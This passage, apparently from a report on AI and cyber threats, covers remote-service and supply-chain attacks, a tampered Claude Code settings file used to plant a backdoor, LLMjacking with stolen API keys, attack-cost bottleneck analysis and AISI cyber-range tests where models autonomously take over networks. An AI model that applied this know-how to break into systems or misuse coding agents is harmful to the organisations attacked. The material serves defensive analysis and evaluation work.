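Remote services let people use a computer or network from somewhere else. Examples are the server Harrow's staff logged in to from home and the connection a supplier might use to maintain Northmere's laboratory machines. The attacker needs access to the service and either a flaw in it or a credential for it, so most of the requirements are the same as for the previous routes. This route is listed separately because a remote service is built to give outsiders control. Someone who gets through a remote-access server is often already inside the network, whereas someone who breaks into a brochure website may be stuck there.

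A model could help an attacker recognise a particular vendor's product, find its known flaws and understand its documentation. There is little evidence that attackers are using models this way against remote-access services. None of the cases from Google's November report that NTN24 and the Hindustan Times describe depends on such a service.

Old equipment is the stronger concern. ITPro reports that energy and other critical sectors still run systems that were never meant to be connected to the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (2026) reports that the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers will use AI against flaws that defenders already know about in such legacy technology in Britain's critical infrastructure.

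The defences are old too. A company can close remote services it doesn't use, require a second login check on the rest, and divide its network so that one compromised connection doesn't give an attacker access to all of it. Northmere's supplier, for example, needs access to the laboratory machines but not to the patient records.

### The software supply chain

In a supply-chain attack, the victim installs the attacker's code because it arrives inside something trusted, such as an update or an open-source component that programmers build on. The attacker has to compromise a supplier, take over a component maintainer's account, or publish a malicious component that people mistake for a real one. This may take more work than one phishing email, but a single success can reach thousands of organisations.

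Language models could plausibly make parts of this route easier, such as writing a component with both useful and malicious functions, or keeping up a false identity as a helpful volunteer. Public statements about the route have focused more on supply chains than on AI. In a June 2026 lecture, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that attackers were exploiting cloud and open-source supply chains to spread malicious code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's report of the lecture, he said attackers' use of cloud-based AI services would grow.

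Defending against poisoned updates conflicts with the advice to patch exposed applications promptly. A company that installs every update within an hour closes n-days quickly, but it installs poisoned updates just as fast. One compromise is to rush security fixes for internet-facing systems and wait a few days before accepting routine updates to other components, which gives others time to notice a problem. Limiting what the machines that build software can reach also helps, since any malicious component will run there first.

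### AI coding assistants as a way in

The attack routes described so far would exist without AI, but companies have also added AI systems that attackers can use. One example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which can read a programmer's files and run commands on their computer. Like many programming tools, it has a settings file that can trigger certain actions automatically.

The Hindustan Times describes an attack on cryptocurrency platforms in the United States and Europe by a suspected North Korean group, which Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. The group altered that settings file so that when a programmer started Claude Code, the computer also downloaded a *backdoor*, a hidden program that lets an attacker return. The intruders then created access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and named them after Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so an administrator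 could easily have mistaken them for part of an approved AI product.

The software around the language model followed its settings, so the attackers didn't have to deceive the model or get past its refusals. Any program that runs instructions at startup can be attacked in a similar way. The attackers also had to get the altered file onto the programmer's computer, and the Hindustan Times doesn't explain how they did it. If they had already broken in, the file let them keep their access. If it came with a shared project that the programmer had downloaded, it gave them their initial access, and the attack closely resembled the supply-chain route.

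Coding assistants are attractive targets because programmers often hold credentials for valuable systems. A company can reduce the risk with controls outside the model, since better refusals would not help. It can review changes to an assistant's settings as carefully as changes to its own software, run the assistant where it can't reach those credentials, and check who created each new access token.

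### LLMjacking

Attackers also steal access to AI models. The security company Sysdig coined the term *LLMjacking* for the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted language models through stolen credentials or exposed connections. The thief typically takes an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use a paid service and identifies the account to bill. The provider sees what looks like ordinary use and charges the victim.

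Sysdig described the first case in May 2024. The attackers entered through a flaw in a web application and found cloud credentials there, and Sysdig estimated that such abuse could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day, according to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers*. Later that year, Sysdig raised its estimate to over $100,000 a day for the most expensive models, CyberInsider reported.

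By 2026, victims were receiving bills of that size. On 2 November, Google and its subsidiary Mandiant published a report on LLMjacking, based partly on break-ins Mandiant investigated that year. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes the report as finding that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in individual incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. These are the severe cases among companies that called in Mandiant, so they are a poor guide to the typical loss.

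Criminals who break into companies supply stolen access to others who run "LLM Mixers", services that pool the access and sell it to subscribers. Help Net Security describes one called Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One attacker supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Covering that bill would take roughly 16,000 monthly subscriptions, which is consistent with Google's view that Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys.

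Attackers usually get in with stolen cloud credentials, but they also look for AI services that their owners have left open. Researchers at Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions against their decoy systems between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Techzine. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* (2026), citing an earlier Google study, reports that password-stealing malware now also copies the settings files of AI tools, where keys are often stored unencrypted. In one case in that study, an intruder used a programmer's exposed GitHub token to enter a company's cloud account, switched on Google's AI service, rented powerful processors and ran an AI system on the company's data, all at the company's expense.

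*Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a related practice that the security company CrowdStrike calls "cost harvesting", in which the attacker aims to run up the victim's bill. It also describes an LLMjacking case from May 2026 in which the attacker's first attempt to use the models failed. The attacker then obtained wider permissions, switched on access and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, until a rate limit slowed them. Rate limits, spending caps and immediate alerts restrict the loss before the monthly invoice arrives.

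LLMjacking matters to a threat model because it changes what attackers can afford and how a developer can stop them, although it happens after an intruder gets in and so isn't an entry route. In the Northmere scenario, the crew had a paid subscription that the developer could close. If they subscribed to a mixer instead, their requests would arrive through a stolen key under the name of an unsuspecting retailer. Closing the account would cut off the retailer, while the mixer switched to another key. The model's refusals would still apply, because stealing a key doesn't change the model. How much of the stolen access goes to cyberattacks is unclear, since the bills show the amount of usage but not the content of the requests.

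### New routes, or more use of old ones

British and American officials and threat analysts mostly say that AI has made familiar attack methods faster. According to techUK, the NCSC has seen real attackers use AI, but only for kinds of attack that already existed. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* quotes Horne as expecting a possible surge in incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told the Hindustan Times that attackers mostly "are still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and at a much larger scale.

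These statements are mainly about attackers' use of AI, so tampered assistants and stolen model access don't contradict them. Victims' use of AI is a separate matter, and the NCSC's review also warns that using it in critical infrastructure gives adversaries more to attack. The methods used against victims' AI are still familiar. MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE altered a settings file, and LLMjackers steal keys. Defenders who already protect settings and keys have to extend that protection to more places, which they can't do if they don't know which AI tools their staff have installed, a problem the NCSC calls "shadow AI".

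The claim that AI has opened no new class of attack is well supported by the attacks that investigators have examined. But an email or a stolen password rarely shows whether the attacker used a model, so the record probably understates AI use. The record also ends in August 2026, and an advance in what models can do may take months to appear in incident reports. That December, Peter Haigh argued in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models changes the calculation of risk for every organisation.

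Attackers can also use speed and scale to defeat a defence without any new method. Harrow Freight may have survived earlier flaws because no skilled criminal thought a haulage firm was worth a day's work. If software can find the server and try the exploit for a few dollars, Harrow loses that protection.

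## Finding the steps that hold attackers back

*Bottleneck analysis* is the search for the stages that use most of the resources in an attack like the one on Harrow, so that a developer knows which kinds of help to test a model for and withhold first. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a critical bottleneck can occur at any stage of the kill chain. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an evaluation method around this analysis.

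### The argument from cost

Some attacks have been rare because they were expensive. Finding a zero-day can take specialists months, so mostly well-funded groups could afford to look for one. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that a model able to do much of this work would lower the cost of such attacks for those groups and bring them within reach of others. Their definition of cost includes time, labour, specialist knowledge and the difficulty of repeating an attack against more victims.

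They propose tracking these costs the way statisticians track inflation, by repeatedly pricing a representative basket of goods. Researchers would reprice a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks, as models improved.

If the argument is right, making a stage of an attack cheaper matters only where its cost was holding attackers back. The cost of writing phishing emails may never have done so. Attackers also respond to cost in different ways. A criminal gang compares it with the likely ransom, while an intelligence service with a fixed staff might use any saving to run more operations.

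### Seven typical attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues identified seven typical attack chains using incident records and more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, all catalogued by Google Threat Intelligence Group. They judged how likely different attacks were from cases linked to known APT groups from more than 20 countries, and gave priority to the attacks that could do the most damage. They then listed likely bottlenecks using Mandiant's detailed reconstructions of past intrusions.

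| Attack chain | Past example | Likely bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Democratic National Committee email leak, 2016 | Researching the target, preparing the malicious file or link, delivering it |
| Malware | WannaCry, 2017 | Writing new malware, spreading it, avoiding detection, staying on the machine |
| Denial of service (flooding a service with traffic) | Attack on Dyn, 2016 | Generating enough traffic, getting past filters |
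| Man-in-the-middle (intercepting traffic between two parties) | Superfish adware, 2015 | Getting into position on the network, dealing with encryption |
| SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website's input) | TalkTalk breach, 2015 | Finding a vulnerable input, getting past firewalls |
| Zero-day attack | Stuxnet, 2010 | Finding the flaw, building a reliable exploit, keeping it secret |
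| Cross-site scripting (planting code in a trusted web page) | Attacks on Roundcube Webmail, 2024 | None listed |

The seven chains can overlap, because phishing is a way in, denial of service is a goal, and a zero-day could be part of several of the others. None of them is built around a stolen password, although real intruders often use one. The 12,000 attempts include only those that Google's analysts found, and they were made with the models available at the time.

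### Pricing thirteen past attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues checked their list of bottlenecks against thirteen major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, NotPetya, the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. They asked ten offensive security specialists at Google to estimate what each phase would cost if a Google security expert of average skill repeated the attack without AI.

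Each specialist estimated ranges for the days of work and direct expenses that two attacks would require. They then saw a colleague's estimates or anonymous comments and could revise their own figures. The researchers converted the working days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of an attack's total cost.

| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
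|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |

Weaponization was the most common bottleneck, and its average cost equals about five months' pay for one of these experts. The largest dollar figure in the table, for actions on objectives, comes almost entirely from the SolarWinds attack. Without it, the average falls from $525,000 to $16,500.

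The paper is also unclear about which attacks the averages cover. It describes the highest figures as averages over the attacks in which a phase was a bottleneck, but an average over only those attacks could not be below the 10 per cent cut-off, and four of the seven shares are. The shares add up to about 100 per cent, so they probably cover all thirteen attacks. The dollar averages could cover either group.

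These figures are all informed guesses. The specialists worked for one company and were estimating figures for attacks that other people had carried out, some more than a decade earlier. Discussing the estimates may have brought them closer together without making them more accurate. The figures also assume a skilled attacker, but the Northmere crew could get stuck at a phase that a Google expert would finish in an afternoon. Because all thirteen attacks succeeded, they are a poor guide to where attackers give up.

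### Adding the chance of failure

The survey estimates what each phase costs but not how often attackers fail at it. A simple formula, which is not in the paper, combines cost with the chance of success. Suppose an attacker who fails at any phase has to start again from the beginning. Let c₁ be the cost of trying the first phase and p₁ the chance of completing it, with c₂ and p₂ for the second phase, and so on.

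Expected cost per success = (c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + …) ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …)

The numerator is the average cost of one attempt. Every attempt includes the cost of the first stage, but the cost of the second is added only if the attacker completes the first, and the cost of the third only if the attacker completes both. The denominator is the chance that an attempt succeeds at every stage. If that chance is one in 20, the attacker needs 20 attempts on average to succeed.

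For example, suppose Harrow has installed the missing fix, and a gang wants to get in through a flaw it has no exploit for.

| Stage | Hours | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far | Average hours per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 10 | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| Exploit development | 200 | 20% | 100% | 200 |
| Delivery | 10 | 50% | 20% | 2 |
| Work inside the network | 80 | 50% | 10% | 8 |

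An attempt takes 220 hours on average and succeeds 5 per cent of the time, so each success takes an average of 4,400 hours. If a model cuts the time needed for reconnaissance by 90 per cent, the gang saves nine hours per attempt, and the average per success falls only to 4,220 hours. If the model instead cuts the time needed for exploit development by 90 per cent, the average falls to 800 hours.

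At $50 an hour, the original attack costs $220,000. Cheaper reconnaissance brings this down to $211,000, and cheaper exploit development to $40,000. If the gang expects a ransom of $100,000, only the cheaper exploits make Harrow worth attacking. To estimate the total harm, an analyst would also need to know how many gangs would respond this way and how much damage each attack would do.

Exploit development takes 91 per cent of the hours in an average attempt on Harrow, but weaponization averaged only 36 per cent of the cost in the survey. If a model did all the weaponization for free, an attack with the survey's average proportions would still cost 64 per cent as much. To cut the cost by 90 per cent, the model would have to take over the five most expensive phases. A model would therefore probably have to be good at most of the chain to make whole attacks drastically cheaper for skilled attackers,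 though a novice stuck at one stage might need help only with that stage.

The assumption that the gang starts again after every failure also matters, because real attackers can keep a working exploit. In this example, the gang would need an average of 1,000 hours to develop one. It could then use the exploit against other firms with the same software, and each success would take an average of 240 hours. Over 20 successful attacks, the average would be 290 hours each, including development, and cutting development time by 90 per cent would reduce that only to 245. A gang with many potential victims therefore has a different bottleneck from one that wants to rob Harrow in particular, even if both have the same skills.

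### Testing a model on the costly stages

Rodriguez and colleagues tested for these bottlenecks with 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that builds security tests for AI models. Pattern Labs had kept the challenges private, so a model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. In each challenge, the model received a goal and a description of the environment, and could take up to 30 steps of one command each.

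The experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash model solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It solved both of the simplest, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. (The paper's introduction gives a total of 12, with none of the hard ones solved.) The model often mistyped commands, or got stuck trying small variations on an approach that had already failed.

Its success rate varied widely by skill:

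- 40 per cent in operational security, which means staying hidden and hard to trace;
- 30 per cent in malware development;
- 11 per cent in reconnaissance and information gathering;
- 6 per cent in exploiting vulnerabilities.

The framework's final step is to combine test results with the cost of each stage in a "cost differential score", which would show how much a model lowers the cost of an attack. The paper reports no value for this score, but it includes a heat map of possible savings by phase for six of the seven chains. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not carry out a whole attack or give much help with a high-impact one.

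That conclusion is now out of date. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), the Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the 12 hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but the company's experts thought it could probably have solved both as intended. Some of the improvement since Gemini 2.0 Flash may come from the test set-up, because the newer models could search the web and had 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge.

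Google DeepMind counted a challenge as solved if a single attempt succeeded. This is a cautious test of whether a model can do something at all, but it is a poor measure of how much effort each success takes. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts gets the same mark as one that succeeds every time.

Computing costs can also change the comparison between models. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model has stronger cyber skills than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. But Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer, did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once the testers accounted for the cost of running it. An attacker paying for their own computing would therefore do better with the ordinary mode, though the cost might not matter to one using a stolen account.

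Google DeepMind had expected models to outgrow the original challenges, so it commissioned a harder set of 13 that covers all seven chains. Each simulates a whole attack, in which a model might have to scout a target, exploit a flaw, map the network behind it and then exploit another flaw. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them.

This result suggests that at least one strong bottleneck remained. If a model had a 70 per cent chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would complete about 24 per cent of its attempts. With ten or more attempts at each of 13 challenges, it would almost certainly have completed some. Gemini 3 Pro therefore probably had a near-zero chance of passing at least one stage, but a count of completed attacks doesn't show which one.

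Other evaluators have seen rapid progress too. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time on average, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, one level above its rating for earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached various danger thresholds, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* by the blogger thezvi. Google's assessment covers other severe risks as well as cyberattacks.

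### When the bottleneck moves

Removing one bottleneck makes the remaining stages more important. In the attack on Harrow, reconnaissance at first takes less than 5 per cent of the time spent on an average attempt. Once exploit development takes 90 per cent less time, that share rises to 25 per cent. Cutting reconnaissance time by 90 per cent would save the gang 180 hours per success, the same as before, but the total would now fall by almost a quarter, from 800 hours to 620. A developer that had dismissed reconnaissance because of the original figures would need to reconsider.

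Rodriguez and colleagues expect this and plan to keep revising the basket, the bottlenecks and the tests. Revising the costs is harder than adding new challenges, because their survey asked what attacks would cost *without* AI. To re-estimate those costs for a gang that already uses a model, specialists would have to judge how much of each stage the model does, how often it fails and how much time people spend checking its work. Google DeepMind did part of this in its work on Gemini 3 Pro by estimating the proportion of each phase that AI could foreseeably automate.

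### When attackers switch methods

Attackers can also avoid a demanding stage by taking another route. Suppose the gang could buy a Harrow employee's password and rob the firm that way for the equivalent of 1,000 hours' work. It would then never spend 4,400 hours on the exploit route. If a model cut the exploit route to 800 hours, the gang would save 200 hours, not 3,600.

Economists have a similar problem, called substitution bias, when they measure inflation. If beef becomes expensive and shoppers buy chicken instead, a basket with the same amount of beef overstates the rise in their cost of living. A fixed basket of attacks can likewise overstate what attackers have to spend, because they switch to whichever method has become cheapest.

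For the same reason, there is a limit to what a developer can achieve by having its model refuse to help. If the model stopped writing exploits, the gang would go back to buying passwords, which would take 200 hours longer. Refusing is more effective against an attacker with no good alternative, such as one whose target has passkeys on every account and no known flaws in its exposed systems.

### Evasion and persistence

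Rodriguez and colleagues count evasion (staying hidden) and persistence (keeping access) among the neglected phases where AI could help attackers substantially. Yet the survey seems to give developers less reason to worry about these activities, because Rodriguez and colleagues place them mainly in installation and command and control, the two phases that were least often bottlenecks.

Both can be true, because a stage can take little work and still ruin an attack when it fails. In the Harrow example, half of the intrusions that reach the network fail there. Suppose they fail because someone at the company notices. If a model cut the work inside the network by 90 per cent without making it any stealthier, the gang's average work per success would fall from 4,400 hours to 4,256. If the work inside the network still took 80 hours but nobody ever noticed, the average would fall to 2,200 hours.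 Being caught at the last stage wastes all the earlier work, including the exploit.

Harrow can use the same arithmetic. If better monitoring cut the gang's chance of success inside the network from 50 to 25 per cent, the gang would need an average of 8,800 hours per success, twice as many as before, even if Harrow did nothing to make exploits harder to write.

Operational security was also where Gemini 2.0 Flash had its highest success rate. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that these challenges may have been easier because they depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. Their benchmark included challenges in which the model had to avoid security software. But many capture-the-flag exercises have no defender, so a model that would set off alarms in a real company can score as well as a stealthy one. To estimate the chance of success inside a network like Harrow's, testers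 would need detection software running and someone responding to its alerts.

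## Exploit chains and multi-stage attacks

The criminal who robbed Harrow needed only one software flaw, but getting into a better-protected computer can take an exploit chain, in which an attacker uses several flaws in sequence. The exploit chain is one part of the attack chain. For example, a clerk at Harrow might open a malicious web page that uses two flaws in her browser and one in her operating system to give a criminal full control of her laptop. That exploit chain could be over in seconds. Getting from the laptop to the backups is a later part of the attack chain, and it could take days without involving another software flaw.

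Exploit chains and multi-stage attacks tend to fail for different reasons. An exploit chain fails if the attacker has no usable flaw for one of the layers. A multi-stage attack, such as one that aims to reach a victim's backups, can usually take several routes, but it has many more steps at which the attacker can make a mistake or attract attention.

### Why hardened software takes several flaws

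Makers of hardened software assume that some part of it will have a flaw, and they design the rest so that one flaw isn't enough to compromise the whole system. For example, the part of a browser that interprets web pages is an obvious target because it has to handle whatever strangers send it. Browser makers therefore confine it to a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that cuts it off from the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes control of that part still needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox and reach the user's files, and perhaps a third to gain administrator rights over the computer.

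Some invented numbers show how much this helps. If a criminal has a one-in-five chance of holding a usable flaw for any given layer, the chance of holding one for all three layers is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. Now suppose an AI model raises the chance for each layer to one in two. The chance of a complete chain rises to 12.5 per cent, about sixteen times as high, although the model made each single flaw only two and a half times as likely. A developer that measured only how well its model finds individual flaws would therefore underestimate the effect on hardened targets. (The sum treats the layers as independent. Someone who knows one company's software very well may find flaws in several layers of it.)

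Some links in an exploit chain look harmless alone. *Why human-speed defense has failed*, a commentary in SC Media, describes a case called SharedRoot, which involved Claude Cowork, an AI agent that works on the user's computer inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that should keep the agent apart from the real one). A flaw in the Linux operating system gave an attacker full rights inside the virtual machine. The damage should have been contained there, but the virtual machine had permission to read and change every file on the real computer. A company that ranks flaws one at a time by severity can easily leave such a combination in place, so the commentary recommends tracing the paths an attacker could take instead of working through a list of flaws.

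### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reports Anthropic's claim that the model can find zero-days in code and turn them into fully working exploits. It adds that the model has already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Both skills matter for exploit chains, which require several flaws and a working exploit for each. The exploits also have to fit together, with each one leaving the target in the state that the next one requires, and a model could be able to break every layer separately but unable to combine the exploits in this way.

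OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 serious, recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs embedded in web pages. During the test, the model found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain. In separate expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working chains from them, including one that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. These are OpenAI's own results, and they come from a special-access version called Daybreak Blue, not the default product.

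Irregular, an outside tester, reached a more limited conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit high-impact vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but had no success against fully hardened ones. The two accounts may not conflict, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning and OpenAI's experts may have guided the model in ways that Irregular did not. Together they support the claim that Astra can build exploit chains against some well-protected software, but they don't establish how often it succeeds or how much help it needs.

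### Why long sequences fail

An attack chain can fail even when no single step is very hard. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model completes each step 90 per cent of the time. If any failure ends the attack, the chance of completing it is 0.9 multiplied by itself 32 times:

0.9³² ≈ 0.034, or about 3 per cent

To have an even chance of finishing, the model would need to complete each step 97.9 per cent of the time.

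Now let the model try each failed step once more. It fails a step only if both tries fail, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Each step now succeeds 99 per cent of the time:

0.99³² ≈ 0.72, or about 72 per cent

Allowing one retry per step has turned an attack that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds, so evaluators care whether a model notices a mistake and tries something else. A model that keeps trying small variations of a failed approach, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did, gains little from retries.

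Even a 3 per cent chance of success can be enough for a criminal who doesn't care which company to rob, because trying the attack on 20 similar firms gives about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The figure of 72 per cent assumes that the second try at a step is independent of the first, which often won't be true. Suppose each step has a 5 per cent chance of being beyond the model, and the other failures are bad luck, so that it still completes 90 per cent of steps on the first try. One retry per step then raises its chance of finishing the attack only to 18 per cent, and unlimited retries only to 19 per cent, because retrying doesn't supply knowledge the model lacks.

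The calculation also assumes that every step is equally difficult and that there is only one path. Attackers can often go around an obstacle, which improves their odds. But a single step can also be so hard that they fail however reliably they complete the others.

### What detection does to the odds

The most important omission is the defender. Every try gives the defender a chance to notice the attack, and failed tries may be especially visible. Suppose each try carries a fixed risk of exposing the attacker, and exposure ends the attack at once. The table still uses the 32 steps, the 90 per cent success rate and the independent retries.

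| Risk of exposure per try | No retries | One retry per step | Unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 72% | 100% |
| 1% | 2% | 51% | 70% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 12% | 16% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 2% | 2% |

An attacker whom nobody is watching will eventually succeed by retrying. But if each try carries a 10 per cent risk of detection, retrying barely helps, because the attacker needs at least 32 tries and has only a 3 per cent chance of making that many undetected.

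Detecting an attack doesn't always stop it, because an alert may sit unread overnight and a fast attacker may finish before anyone acts on it. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, the agents took more than 17,000 actions, most of which failed. SC Media reports that the company's own AI-assisted detection gave the first signals. The agents could continue after thousands of failures, but each failure gave a detection system another event to examine.

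### The Last Ones

The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models on cyber ranges to test whether they can carry out whole attack sequences. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute started with public capture-the-flag exercises but found them unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing real defenders' monitoring.

The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. AISI designed the attack as a sequence of 32 steps and planted vulnerabilities along the way. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, although its earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, put the figure at 14.

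The paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million *tokens*, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no particular technical skill from the operator. Northmere's three ticket fraudsters could therefore partly substitute money for expertise.

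In April 2026, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the range, doing so in three of ten attempts. The Decoder reports that a newer version finished in six of ten attempts in May. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be chance, but chance can't explain the rise from 1.7 steps to complete takeovers.

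The steps varied in difficulty. The best run in the earlier paper reached step 22 of 32, but covered only about six of the 14 hours of expert work. On those figures, an expert would average about 16 minutes on each of the first 22 steps and about 48 minutes on each of the last ten. A model's average number of steps is therefore a poor guide to how close it is to finishing. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. If every step had been equally hard for it, it should have finished about one attempt in five, but it finished none.

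Success on one network also didn't guarantee success on another. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview couldn't complete it in April. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems rather than the industrial machinery, so AISI learned little about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment. The May version completed both ranges.

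The Last Ones corresponds to the top row of the detection table. It had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could autonomously attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once someone had given it access, but could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges, and in December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, the hardest so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security architecture, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

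The network has three separate systems of Windows accounts, for corporate work, management, and research and development. Staff use single sign-on, administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive tasks, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software monitors the machines for malicious activity. Each model started on an attacking machine that could reach the network but had no login credentials. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section and gave them no other guidance.

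AISI had not planted a route to that goal, which removes the "presumption of guilt" that Liu and colleagues criticised. But a failure would have been hard to interpret, because there might have been no route to find.

The number of successful runs comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security.

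| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No runs | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the cyber range.

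Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that the model never fails, since a model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would have about a one-in-20 chance of the same record. But the results are far above the 3 per cent in the reliability calculation, and the way the models worked helps to explain why. Help Net Security quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and combined what they learned across different systems. They also built tools and repaired broken ones. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. A model that works this way learns why a step failed, so it can overcome some of the missing knowledge that would defeat plain retries.

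The price also changes the calculation for Harrow in the previous section, where the gang had to pay for 19 failed attempts for every success. The Astra models had no failed attempts in Zero Energy, so there were none to pay for. The $168 covers only the computing, not what a real attacker would spend on getting into the network, avoiding its defenders and profiting from the result.

### How the test conditions affected the result

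Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. The most problematic was an error in the range's router that let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no credentials, and AISI called their position "assumed compromise", according to Mathur. Security testers often choose this starting point to see how far an intruder could get after the first break-in. The result is therefore poor evidence about whether the models could break into a network, although it is good evidence about how they move through one.

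Protective software ran automatically on the network, but no person or AI system watched for alerts, investigated them or cut off compromised machines. The median run lasted 15 or 42 hours, which would have given a security team a good deal of time to respond.

AISI also switched off Windows protections that isolate sensitive parts of the system, because they worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. These included Credential Guard, which protects stored login secrets. The models' task was to recover the stored hash of an administrator's password, so its absence is a significant gap. It isn't clear whether Credential Guard would have stopped the models or only made them take another route.

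The Windows systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A company that installs updates promptly might have closed some flaws that remained open in the range. But the models had no internet connection, so they couldn't look up newly disclosed flaws or download tools.

OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards were also off, because AISI wanted to measure the models' capabilities rather than what customers could get them to do. An attacker using the public product would have to get past refusals and monitoring. Attackers may not face these barriers for long, because users of open-weight models can remove safeguards altogether. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models with comparable cyber skills during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

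The network was small and had no cloud identity services, no real users and none of the forgotten systems that build up in a working company. Some of these differences would make a real attack harder, since a larger network takes longer to explore and cloud-based security tools might block methods that worked in the range. Others would make it easier, since real users can fall for phishing and forgotten systems often have old flaws. Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

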